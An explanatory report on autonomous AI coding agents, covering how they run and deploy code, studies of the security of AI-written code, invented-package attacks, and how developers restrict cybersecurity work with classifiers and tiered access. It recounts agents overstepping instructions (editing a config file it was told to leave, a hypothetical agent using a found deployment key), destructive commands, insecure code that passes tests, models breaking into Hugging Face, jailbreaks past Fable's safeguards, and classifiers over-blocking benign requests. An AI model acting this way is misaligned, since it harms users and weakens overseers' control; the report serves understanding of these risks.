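# Autonomous AI Coding: What Code Gets Written, Where It Runs and Who Controls Its Scope

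## How AI systems write, run and deploy code

Autonomous AI coding is the use of AI systems to write computer programs, run them and put them into service with little human involvement. Such a system, called a coding agent, is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) inside a program that lets it edit files, run commands and call online services in a loop until it finishes a task. Earlier tools completed a line or proposed a function, and a programmer decided whether to keep it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a study of failures in coding tools, describes the change since then as a shift from "suggestion to execution". A model's mistake can now change a live system before any human sees it.

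*From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (De La Cruz, 2026) analysed public talks, essays and research papers on how programmers' work is changing. It predicts that engineers will spend less time on first drafts of code and more on stating what they want, supervising agents and validating the results. How much validation happens in practice depends on the route the code takes from request to live system. A person can check the code at several points along that route, but the technology doesn't require it at any of them.

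### One bug fix, from request to release

In an invented example, a web shop has an ordinary bug that applies the discount twice when a customer presses the back button on the payment page and then returns. The shop's developer describes the problem to a coding agent in a sentence and asks for a fix.

The program around the model is the harness, which supplies the model's tools, passes on its actions and applies permission rules. It sends the model the developer's request, a list of the available tools and any standing instructions for the project. A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file itself and instead writes a tool call, a short structured request such as "search the project for the word *discount*". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which writes the next tool call. The agent finds the checkout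 file, reads it, sees that the discount applies every time the page loads, and edits the line. It then writes a test that loads the payment page twice, runs all the shop's tests, finds that the edit has broken an older test, and tries again. When the tests pass, the model writes a closing message without a tool call, which ends the loop.

At this stage, many harnesses can ask the developer for approval before each command or edit. The developer can turn these requests off or have a second model allow or block actions instead.

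Commands that an agent runs on the developer's laptop can reach whatever the developer's account can reach, unless someone has restricted them. That often includes credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove their holder is allowed to use a system. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and processes a program can reach. An agent inside a sandbox can run the shop's tests without having access to the developer's email.

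So far the fix exists only in the agent's working copy. The agent then commits the change, which records it in the project's history, and opens a pull request, which proposes adding it to the main version of the code. A server automatically reruns the tests on a clean machine. A colleague may then read the diff, the list of lines added and removed, or approve it at a glance. The project may instead accept a review by another model or let the agent merge the change with no review.

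In many companies, merging the code starts deployment automatically. A deployment pipeline builds the new version and installs it first on staging, a copy of the shop with made-up customers, and then on production, the live shop that real customers use. Some companies have a person start the production release, while others automatically release any version that passes the tests. After the release, someone may monitor the error reports, or the company may learn of problems only when customers complain.

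Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools from GitHub, the site where most open software projects keep their code, and confirmed 547 of them as real safety failures. More than 65% of these failures arose during bug fixing or setup and configuration. The reports leave out all the fixes that went well, so they don't show that bug fixing is riskier than other work. But even a modest request can have serious consequences. The researchers rated 326 of the 547 failures high or critical in severity.

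### What acts now and what acts later

The agent in the web shop did two different things. It ran commands, and it wrote a program.

A command takes effect as soon as the agent runs it. If the agent had deleted a folder of product photos, they would have been gone before any colleague opened the pull request, and rejecting the pull request would not have restored them. The new code for discounts, by contrast, did nothing when the agent saved it. It runs every time a customer pays, on the shop's servers and perhaps in the customer's browser, and will keep doing so long after the agent's session has ended.

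A check that works for the commands an AI system runs can be useless for the code it writes, and vice versa. An approval prompt or a sandbox can stop a bad command, but the sandbox no longer restricts the code once it is deployed to production. Tests, review and a trial on staging can stop bad code before it is deployed, but a bad command will already have run by then.

Al Hasan and Biswas describe an incident from September 2025 in which a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, to patch a live service hosted on Cloudflare. The developer told the agent to add new code and leave the existing code alone. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and added a software library without checking that it worked on Cloudflare's servers. These edits caused harm only when the software ran. The first stopped the system from starting, and the second crashed production until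 the developer rolled the service back. The developer said the agent had pushed the code without waiting for anyone to verify it.

The line between the two is not always clear. Another developer in the same collection asked an agent to set up cloud services for a development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and needlessly duplicated other services, without warning the developer about the price. Six months later the developer received a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. The setup commands took effect immediately, but nearly all the charges built up afterwards. Tests can also blur the line, by causing effects during the session that would normally come later. If the shop's program emails a receipt after each order, and the agent tests it with real addresses, customers get those emails during the session.

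### Which code, which permissions, which targets

In autonomous coding, people use "scope" for the kinds of code a model will write, the permissions an agent acts with, and its targets, which are the particular files, databases, servers or accounts its actions affect. It helps to consider these limits separately, because the web shop can get any one of them wrong even when the other two are right.

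Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent for a checkout form that secretly copies every customer's card number into a file for resale. No permission setting blocks the work, because the agent is making an ordinary change to a web page, in files and a project it is allowed to edit. The model would have to recognise from the request or the code that this is a kind of program it should not write.

In the example of the honest discount fix, the code is correct and belongs on the shop's server, but the developer plans to release it personally on Monday, after a weekend sale. On Friday night the agent finds a deployment key in a settings file it can read and uses it to release the fix. Nobody meant the agent to be able to do this. The customers may never notice, but the action is still out of scope because the user hasn't approved everything a credential makes possible.

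An agent can run a sound script on the wrong target. Suppose the bug has left false totals in several hundred real orders. The developer gives the agent write access to both the staging and production databases so that it can rehearse the repair on staging and then apply it to production. The rehearsal script starts by emptying the orders table and filling it with invented orders, which is a normal way to begin a test. The agent runs the script with the production address and wipes out the shop's real orders.

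A model that reliably refuses to write card-stealing code can still empty the wrong database table. Tighter permissions would have saved the orders only if the developer had thought to withhold production access until the rehearsal was over, and they would not have stopped the card thief.

### How much agents now do

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit evaluator METR introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs for it. The best model in early 2025 had a horizon of around 50 minutes, slightly less than the hour a programmer might need to fix the discount bug. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new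 and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The 27-hour horizon measures how long tasks take a human, not how long the agent runs. The agent fails half its attempts at tasks of that length, and failed attempts still run commands. The figure is also uncertain, because human times in the new task set are mostly estimates, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's method with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

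Everyday work is harder for the models than tasks with checkable answers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Faisal also cites a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published. At an 80% success rate, it puts the horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, 41 and 33 times shorter than METR's chart would suggest. Much of programming does have checkable answers, though, because tests can be run on a program. Where a project has good tests, agents can already do far more than fix a bug.

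*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one such project in detail. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner is describing his employer's own model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. In May 2026 he used it to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The job took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at the peak, and would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

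The agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their fastest, and the final change added more than a million lines. No one could read all of that, so Sumner concentrated on the process that produced it. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on the other 1,445. After one copy of Claude wrote a piece of code, two others reviewed it, given only the diff and an instruction to assume it was wrong. When something went wrong, Sumner changed the instructions for the whole process and left the agents to fix the individual error. He compared many passages with the originals, checked that the tests were really running, and merged the change himself once they all passed on six platforms. He was not yet ready to release it.

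The agents' commands caused trouble about two minutes into the full run. One copy of Claude set aside uncommitted changes in a folder it shared with the others, another restored them, and then one of the copies ran a command that discards such changes. Sumner had the instructions amended to forbid these commands. Instructions were not enough for the test suite, parts of which start thousands of processes or use up all of a machine's network connections. It needed, in Sumner's words, "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system cap memory and processor use, but the machine still crashed several times.

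Errors in the new code surfaced later. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, which are things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. All have since been fixed, and the new version also fixes 128 old bugs. One regression came from a line that looks nearly the same in Zig and Rust. The line contains a check that Zig runs in every build of the program. Rust leaves the equivalent check out of the builds that go to users, which in this case also removed a step the program needed. As a result, the program worked in the developers' debug builds but failed in some users' projects.

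Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on Bun and included the Rust port from version 2.1.181, released on June 17. The programmer Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the version number Bun 1.4.0, when the newest Bun release on GitHub was still 1.3.14. The agent-written port was therefore running on users' computers about five weeks after the merge, before its official release, and by Sumner's account "barely anyone noticed".

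## What code AI systems write and where it ends up

Source files usually don't record whether a person or a model wrote them, so anyone measuring AI-written code in real projects has to find it first. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to recognise it from the text of the code alone. They ran a detector over the files that changed between January 2022 and mid-2025 in the 1,000 most popular repositories (project code stores) on GitHub, and over more than 7,000 code changes linked to publicly listed security flaws.

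The paper's abstract reports that AI-written code is concentrated in tests, documentation, boilerplate (standard code that many programs need in nearly the same form) and glue code, which connects one component to another, while people still write most of the core logic and the security-critical configuration. The detailed figures only partly support this. The detector tagged 39% of documentation files and 10% of configuration and data files as AI-written, but it tagged a smaller share of tests (22%) than of core logic (34%). Glue code had no category of its own.

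### Three ways to find AI-written code

The detector combines five older detectors designed for ordinary prose. The most precise of the five runs first and labels a file AI-written if its confidence is above 90%. Otherwise, the detector uses a weighted average of all five, in which the most precise one counts double. Wang and colleagues tested it on human-written files from 2008 to 2010, before AI coding tools existed, and on an equal number they generated with 11 language models. It classified 71.8% of the files correctly.

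The published accuracy figures imply that the detector also mistook about 29% of the human files for AI code. At that error rate, a language with no AI code would score around 29%. The study's results for real projects range from 25% for Java to 45% for TypeScript, so the Java figure is compatible with no AI code. The TypeScript figure has a different problem. The language appeared in 2012, so the human test files cannot have included any TypeScript. The test files also left out documentation and configuration, the categories with the highest and lowest AI shares. The study's estimate that AI contributed 60% to 68% throughout 2022 looks wrong too, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November.

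Two studies from March 2026 identify AI-written code by looking for developers' statements that AI wrote it, rather than by guessing from style. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" that named one of 11 tools. They removed comments about other uses of AI, then worked out which function or file each remaining comment described. This gave them 42,792 functions and other pieces of code, and 9,843 whole files. They checked 100 of each by hand and found that 87 of the pieces and 98 of the files were the code that the comment described as AI-written.

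Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, used the project history instead. They counted a commit as AI-written if its author was an agent's account or if the commit message credited an AI tool as co-author. They analysed 302,579 such commits made with GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, from 6,299 repositories. The credit was genuine in all 99 commits that they could check by hand. A credited commit can still contain a person's edits, and the history doesn't show how many.

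Both methods rarely mistake human code for AI code, but they miss all the AI code that nobody declared. They can't show how much of the world's code AI writes, and the declared code may not be typical. A developer who writes "generated by ChatGPT" above a function may also have checked it more carefully than most. ChatGPT and similar general-purpose models dominate the comments that Mao and colleagues collected, so their sample probably reflects code pasted from a chat window more than the work of agents. The commit credits capture agents better, but only those that sign their work, and only in public projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark).

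Within those limits, Mao and colleagues found that developers mostly used AI for small, local changes. Commits with AI code touched fewer files and lines than comparable human commits in the same projects. About 62% of the AI commits fell in the 30 days before a release, compared with 69% of the human ones. Over the following 90 days, the AI code needed more follow-up edits and took longer to stabilize. A study of commented snippets would not capture a very different use of AI such as Sumner's million-line translation of Bun.

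### What goes wrong in it

Liu and colleagues ran scanners, programs that search code for known bad patterns without running it, on the files in each commit before and after the change. A problem counted against the AI only if it was new and sat on a line that the commit had changed. They found 484,366 problems:

| Type | Share | A common example |
|---|---|---|
| Code smells, which make code harder to maintain | 89.3% | An error handler that catches every error and hides it |
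| Correctness issues, which can make a program fail | 6.0% | A variable that the code uses but never defines |
| Security issues | 4.7% | A file path built from unchecked input |

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. In a hand check, 86% of the reported problems were real. The commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added more correctness issues than they removed, and about one and a half times as many security issues. The researchers did not compare these AI-credited commits with human ones, because people use AI without saying so and a "human" group would contain an unknown amount of AI code. The results therefore don't show whether people would have done better.

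Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that near-identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects, which would mean that one model's repeated mistake could create the same vulnerability in many programs. The paper gives no count of these templates, but it does show that some kinds of flaw are unusually common in code that the detector tagged as AI-written. The tagged code accounted for 51% of the samples with one type of output-escaping error and 43% of those with one type of cryptographic error. These figures are evidence that certain kinds of mistake recur, but they don't show that near-identical code recurs, and some of the pattern may come from the detector's errors.

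Other research also finds the same few mistakes repeatedly. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 675 security-related pull requests by coding agents. Of these, 104 introduced at least one new scanner finding, and six types of weakness made up more than 80% of the 853 findings. The most common was a search pattern so inefficient that an attacker can stall the program by entering certain text.

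Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave security-sensitive coding tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. They confirmed that the code passed its tests but was insecure in 170 of 1,030 runs. In one case, an agent was asked to fix a program that passed outside input to the operating system as a command. The agent added a check on the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The code still passed because the tests used only harmless input. Different frameworks produced similar insecure solutions. The mistakes may have come from the model they shared, but the shared tasks and prompts could also explain the similarity.

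Mao and colleagues found duplicated lines in 14% of AI code and 28% of human code, mostly because people copied code from one file to another. But they measured duplication within files and projects, so their measure won't catch a model writing the same flawed function for two unrelated users.

### Is AI code less secure than human code?

The best-known figure on the security of AI-written code comes from a 2021 study by Pearce and colleagues, who found vulnerabilities in about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions. At the time, Copilot completed code inside an editor. The researchers built their prompts around known weaknesses and did not have people complete the same prompts. The result, now mostly of historical interest, showed that a model could readily produce insecure code, but not how often it does so in ordinary work or whether a programmer would do better.

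A fair comparison needs human code that does a similar job. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 human-written functions from open-source projects in Python, Java and C with versions written by three AI models. Each model wrote its version from the description attached to the original function, and the researchers ran the same security scanner on all the code. The table gives the share of functions with at least one security finding.

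| Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

In Python and Java, every model did worse than the human programmers, although Qwen was only slightly worse in Python. The models' functions were about half as long, so the gap per line is wider than the gap in the table. Much of DeepSeek's poor result in Java came from debugging code left in place and sensitive information written to logs.

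The human-written C code had 13,565 serious findings, more than the C code from DeepSeek (11,491), Qwen (6,580) or the OpenAI model (5,941). The main reason was that the models produced fewer buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Qwen's count was also low partly because 16% of its functions were missing or too malformed for the scanner to read.

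Mao and colleagues also made a matched comparison, but with code that developers had accepted into real projects. For each AI-written piece, they looked for one or two human-written pieces in the same repository and language, preferably of similar length and from a nearby folder. The human code predated the project's first known use of AI. The scanner raised 10.0 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.6 per 1,000 lines of human code. Around half the alerts in both groups were for unused or ineffective code, which is seldom dangerous. The rates of high-risk alerts were nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.52 per 1,000 lines.

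The two comparisons gave opposite results in all three languages that Improta and colleagues studied. In their experiment, AI code had more serious findings than human code in Python and Java and fewer in C. In the repositories, AI code had a lower density of high-risk alerts than human code in Python and Java and a higher density in C. The studies used different scanners, and one counted findings per function while the other counted alerts per line. But the most important difference is probably that developers had chosen to keep the code in the repositories, while no one had reviewed, corrected or rejected the code in the experiment. Review may have removed the worst of the AI code, or the developers who label AI code may be more careful than others, but the data can't separate these explanations.

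Wang and colleagues also compared AI and human code, but without matching the samples. The median severity of flaws was almost the same in both, at 7.0 and 7.1 on a ten-point scale. Flaws in the AI-tagged code were somewhat more often exploitable over a network (87% against 81%). A detector that misclassifies many files makes the groups look more alike than they are, so the similar medians are weak evidence that flaws in AI and human code are equally severe.

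The evidence does not support a general claim that AI code is less secure than human code. Unreviewed Python and Java from the models in the experiment was less secure, but AI code that developers had accepted and labelled was about as secure as the older code around it. Neither comparison covers the newest models. Improta and colleagues tested one later model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks from a set they had chosen for being prone to problems. The scanner found security weaknesses in about a third of its answers, but they report no human score on the same tasks.

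### Code on the public internet

A security flaw matters more when strangers can reach the code. An insecure script on one developer's laptop can do little harm until someone feeds it hostile input. On a public website, anyone can send such input, and attackers use automated tools to try known weaknesses on every site they find.

Until recently, putting an application online took enough skill that at least one person involved could usually read the code. In "vibe coding", the user describes an application in ordinary language and the AI designs, writes and often deploys it, so no one involved needs that skill. Lovable, a vibe-coding platform for web applications, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026.

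*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited the security of applications written mostly by AI. The researchers searched GitHub for projects made with Lovable or Claude Code and kept those in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines. That left 9,041 applications, nearly all for the web. About 11% of the web applications were publicly online, and the researchers picked 200 of these at random. Four AI auditors examined each one. Another agent then discarded the weaker reports, partly by sending harmless test requests to the live sites, and two researchers reviewed the rest.

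Of the 200 applications, 91% had at least one vulnerability. The researchers found 1,186 vulnerabilities in total, about six per application, and rated two thirds of them high or critical. One healthcare platform exposed a large amount of customer information. Another flaw let an attacker run commands on an application's server and take full control of it.

There is no comparable figure to the 91% for applications written by people. Four auditors and a round of live tests would find flaws in many human-built websites, so the figure shows that these applications are insecure but not that AI made them worse. The researchers also selected projects by how much of the code AI had written, not by the builders' programming skill, so some builders may be experienced programmers who chose not to read the code. Counting the applications built by people who could not have read the code would require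 asking the builders.

Broken access control, where an application fails to check whether a user is allowed to see or change a particular record, was among the most common flaws. Wang and colleagues looked at publicly listed flaws and put only about 10% of the AI-tagged ones in that category. The difference is probably because people in an established project have already decided who may see what, and a model that adds a function works within those rules. When an AI builds the whole application, it has to make the rules as well. A scan of single functions, like the one by Improta and colleagues, can easily overlook a missing check because each function may be fine by itself.

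Applications sometimes leak data even though their code isn't at fault. In May 2026 the Israeli security firm Red Access published the results of a search for applications built with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, which follows WIRED's report on the same research, instead reports more than 5,000 applications with essentially no access controls, of which close to 2,000 seemed to expose private data. The number of real leaks is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than two, and the source is a company that sells security. But Axios checked several of the exposed applications itself, including one with details of a shipping company's vessels.

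Some of the tools had made applications public by default, and search engines had indexed many of those applications. An employee could ask for an internal tracking page, get one that worked, and publish the company's data without knowing it. The only fault a code review would have found was that anyone could open the page.

### Code that other projects reuse

Most programs consist largely of other people's code, which developers download in ready-made packages. A mistake in a popular package therefore affects every program that uses the faulty part until the program's owner installs a corrected version.

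Liu and colleagues describe two flaws that AI coding tools introduced into software projects. The agent Devin changed Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages with more than 98,000 stars on GitHub. The new code referred to a variable called "cache" that did not exist, so any program that called the affected function would crash. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it. In a Microsoft project, Copilot wrote a database query that inserted a table name from the user without checking it. An attacker might have used this to read or change other data, and the flaw stayed in the project for several weeks.

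The researchers could follow 464,900 problems, and 22.7% of them were still in the latest version of the code. The share was about the same among problems more than nine months old. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers counted a problem as gone when someone deleted or rewrote the whole file, even if no one had noticed the problem.

Review before merging sometimes catches the most flawed code. In Rabbi and colleagues' sample of security-related pull requests, maintainers rejected the one with the most scanner findings (109), but they merged 52% of the pull requests overall, including many with flaws. They often rejected pull requests for reasons such as inactivity or missing tests rather than security.

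### Packages that do not exist

AI-written code also uses outside packages, and models sometimes recommend ones that do not exist, a mistake people rarely make. The invented names sound plausible, such as a known package's name with "-ai" added to the end.

When an AI model invents a package name, the installation fails and does no harm unless someone has published a package under that name. Python developers get most of their packages from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript developers from one called npm. Anyone with an email address can publish there, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can ask popular models for code, note the package names they invent, and publish malicious packages under those names. The next developer whose model invents the same name will install the attacker's program. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

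Spracklen and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 and found that, on average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test with the same prompts on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and found rates from 3.6% to 5.0%. The one open model, from DeepSeek, had a rate of 4.8%, within the range of the commercial models. But the best of the five was no better than the best model of 2024.

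These figures come from a revised version of the study, published in November 2026, which corrected an overcount. In Python, the name a program uses to load a package can differ from the name the registry lists it under, and earlier versions of the study had counted some correct loading names as invented. Churilov removed these and checked the remaining names against the live registries, and every model's rate fell by about a fifth.

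The same caution applies to a higher figure for the small models that people run on their own computers. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a checking program flagged 21.7% of the packages that these models recommended. Only half of the flagged names, about 11% of all the recommended packages, were missing from PyPI. The other half were existing packages that the program marked as suspicious. One was "skimage", the name Python programs use to load the image package scikit-image.

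All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. This is better evidence of a shared mistake than anything in the research on insecure templates, because the models come from four different companies and the names match exactly. Just over half differ by one character from a real package's name. An attacker who registered one of the available names could reach users of all five models, and Churilov estimates that finding such names would cost about $1,160 in model fees.

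So far attackers have made little use of this. Of 2,282 invented names in the study, someone registered 25 within about six months, and one of those packages carried malware. Churilov had accidentally left the list of shared names public for most of that time, but the published names were no more likely to be registered than similar unpublished ones. However, the groups were so small that the comparison would have missed any increase smaller than one from about 1% to 10%.

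A coding agent could raise or lower the risk from invented package names. Churilov tested models that could not look anything up, whereas an agent that searches the registry before installing a package might avoid most invented names. If an agent installs without searching and nobody has registered the name, it gets an error message and can correct itself. If an attacker has registered the name, the package installs without an error, and its code can run immediately with whatever access the agent has. The agent may then add the package to the project's list of requirements, so that the same code goes into production with the next release.

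Checking that a package exists is not enough to prevent this. The models in Churilov's study also suggested at least 23 names of real packages that the registries had removed for containing malware.

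## Limiting the kinds of code a model will write

Unlike insecure templates and invented packages, which are accidents, the card-stealing checkout form is deliberate. Permissions can't block it, so the company that developed the model is mainly responsible for preventing it. The company can restrict code by subject by training the model to refuse requests for certain kinds of program, passing those requests to a weaker model, or accepting them only from vetted users.

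Cybersecurity is the main restricted subject in coding. Much of the dispute concerns exploits, programs that use a flaw in other software to do something its owner never allowed, such as running an intruder's commands.

### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has cybersecurity restrictions. Claude Mythos 5 doesn't have those restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic argued that models this capable could give attackers help they could not find elsewhere, and that an answer useful to a defender can be dangerous if given to someone else.

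Fable's restrictions depend on classifiers, separate AI systems that check the model's traffic for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. In a later post, Anthropic sorted such requests into four classes. The classifiers are meant to block all "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware or spyware, and, for now, "high-risk dual use", which includes writing exploits and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). They allow many "low-risk" requests, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, but still block a large fraction. Debugging, secure coding and patching count as benign, and when the classifiers block them, it is usually by mistake.

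OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after delaying it to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first the company has placed at that level. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write exploits for them without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led test, it built a chain of exploits that took over a browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports tests on flaws from the previous three months, which the model was unlikely to have seen in training. Astra scored 39.0% at turning them into working exploits, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that ordinary users face.

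The public version of Astra reviews code for security and writes patches, but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real. OpenAI first opened the advanced functions to a small group of testers. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the organisations.

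OpenAI gives wider access through Daybreak, its programme for security work, which has a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for advanced testing. In September OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced functions to Blue users. But according to its current help page, Blue users get fewer refusals from Astra only within an organisation that also has Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red access, which individuals cannot apply for.

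| Version | Who can use it | Security work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | General users | Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Project Glasswing partners | No cybersecurity classifiers in the way |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | ChatGPT subscribers and business customers | Reviews and patches code, refuses to write exploits |
| GPT-6 Astra, higher-risk accounts | Users whom OpenAI has flagged | Refuses a broader range of requests |
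| GPT-6 Astra, reduced refusals | Approved users in organisations with Red approval | Helps with advanced testing, within OpenAI's rules |

OpenAI decides who gets Daybreak access by considering the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Reduced refusals are off by default, so these users must turn them on.

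### The same program for a test and an attack

The simplest argument for refusing to write certain code has three premises: some code is dangerous whoever runs it, a model can recognise such code from the request, and a refusal keeps it from people who would misuse it.

Whether code is dangerous almost always depends on who runs it. Suppose the owner of the web shop hires a security tester, who asks a model for a program that tries leaked passwords on the shop's login page. The tester wants to warn customers who have reused a stolen password. A thief could use the same program, unchanged, to take over those customers' accounts.

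Anthropic agrees that all security capabilities are dual use. Even its prohibited class includes techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading antivirus software. The company blocks them because they help attackers far more than defenders. For the high-risk class, it says that whether work is legitimate or harmful depends on who does it and under what authorisation. It expects to keep blocking that class until it can better limit access to people it knows to be acting in good faith.

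Some code helps attackers much more than defenders when anyone can get it. That justifies restricting such code by default, but not refusing it to a tester whose identity and permission the company has checked, so it supports tiered access.

A user's tier can greatly affect which requests a model completes. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with all safeguards on. OpenAI removed the filters around the model for Blue users, but it still completed only 2.0%, so the model's own training was enough to stop nearly all of these requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI retrained for Red users, completed 95.0%.

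Anthropic's high-risk class also includes security assessments of industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment in places such as power stations and water works. This is a developer's rule about testing and attacking such systems, not a safety regulator's rule about AI-written code. Anthropic's list does not prohibit ordinary control software, such as a program that opens a valve when the pressure gets too high.

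### Recognising a harmful request

A security tester's permission to attack a login page does not appear in the code, and a thief can claim to have the same permission. A classifier has to judge from the text and whatever else the company knows about the account. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin catches more harmful requests that look harmless, but it also stops more honest users. Anthropic made Fable's margin wider than any earlier model's.

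The model can also comply with requests that it should refuse. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI chose these requests to defeat the safeguards, and Astra also has filters and monitoring around it, so the remaining 8.5% is not a failure rate for ordinary use. The results do show that training a model to refuse is not enough on its own.

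A harmful program can consist of parts that are harmless by themselves. Ordinary web shops have code that reads forms and code that saves files, and a form that steals card details needs both. If someone requests the parts separately, no single request may reveal their purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore started to look across requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI gives its monitoring systems more context from other conversations when it considers a user high risk. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate for such attacks, so it's hard to judge how much this helps.

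### What a refusal withholds

A refusal keeps code from an attacker only if the attacker can't get it elsewhere. Soon after Fable's launch, researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Their report led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic then ran its own tests and found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that Fable had revealed nothing that other models couldn't, but it named the models, so others could check.

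Refusing those requests would have withheld very little. Anthropic accounts for this by trying to block only the search for flaws that other widely available models can't find. Its proposed scale for rating jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would rate as severe, but the same output today would rate zero because every security scanner detects the flaw. A restriction on finding flaws therefore loses its value as other models catch up, even if it works perfectly.

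Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to limit because their developers cannot monitor how people use the copies or take them back. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. An attacker whom Anthropic's models refuse can also switch to an open model.

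The companies reply that a restriction can be useful even if some people get around it. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of harmful work. It aims to make these jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Testers in a public bounty programme found no such jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. This is fair evidence that misusing Fable takes considerable effort, but attackers can choose another model, so it does not show that an attack takes more effort overall.

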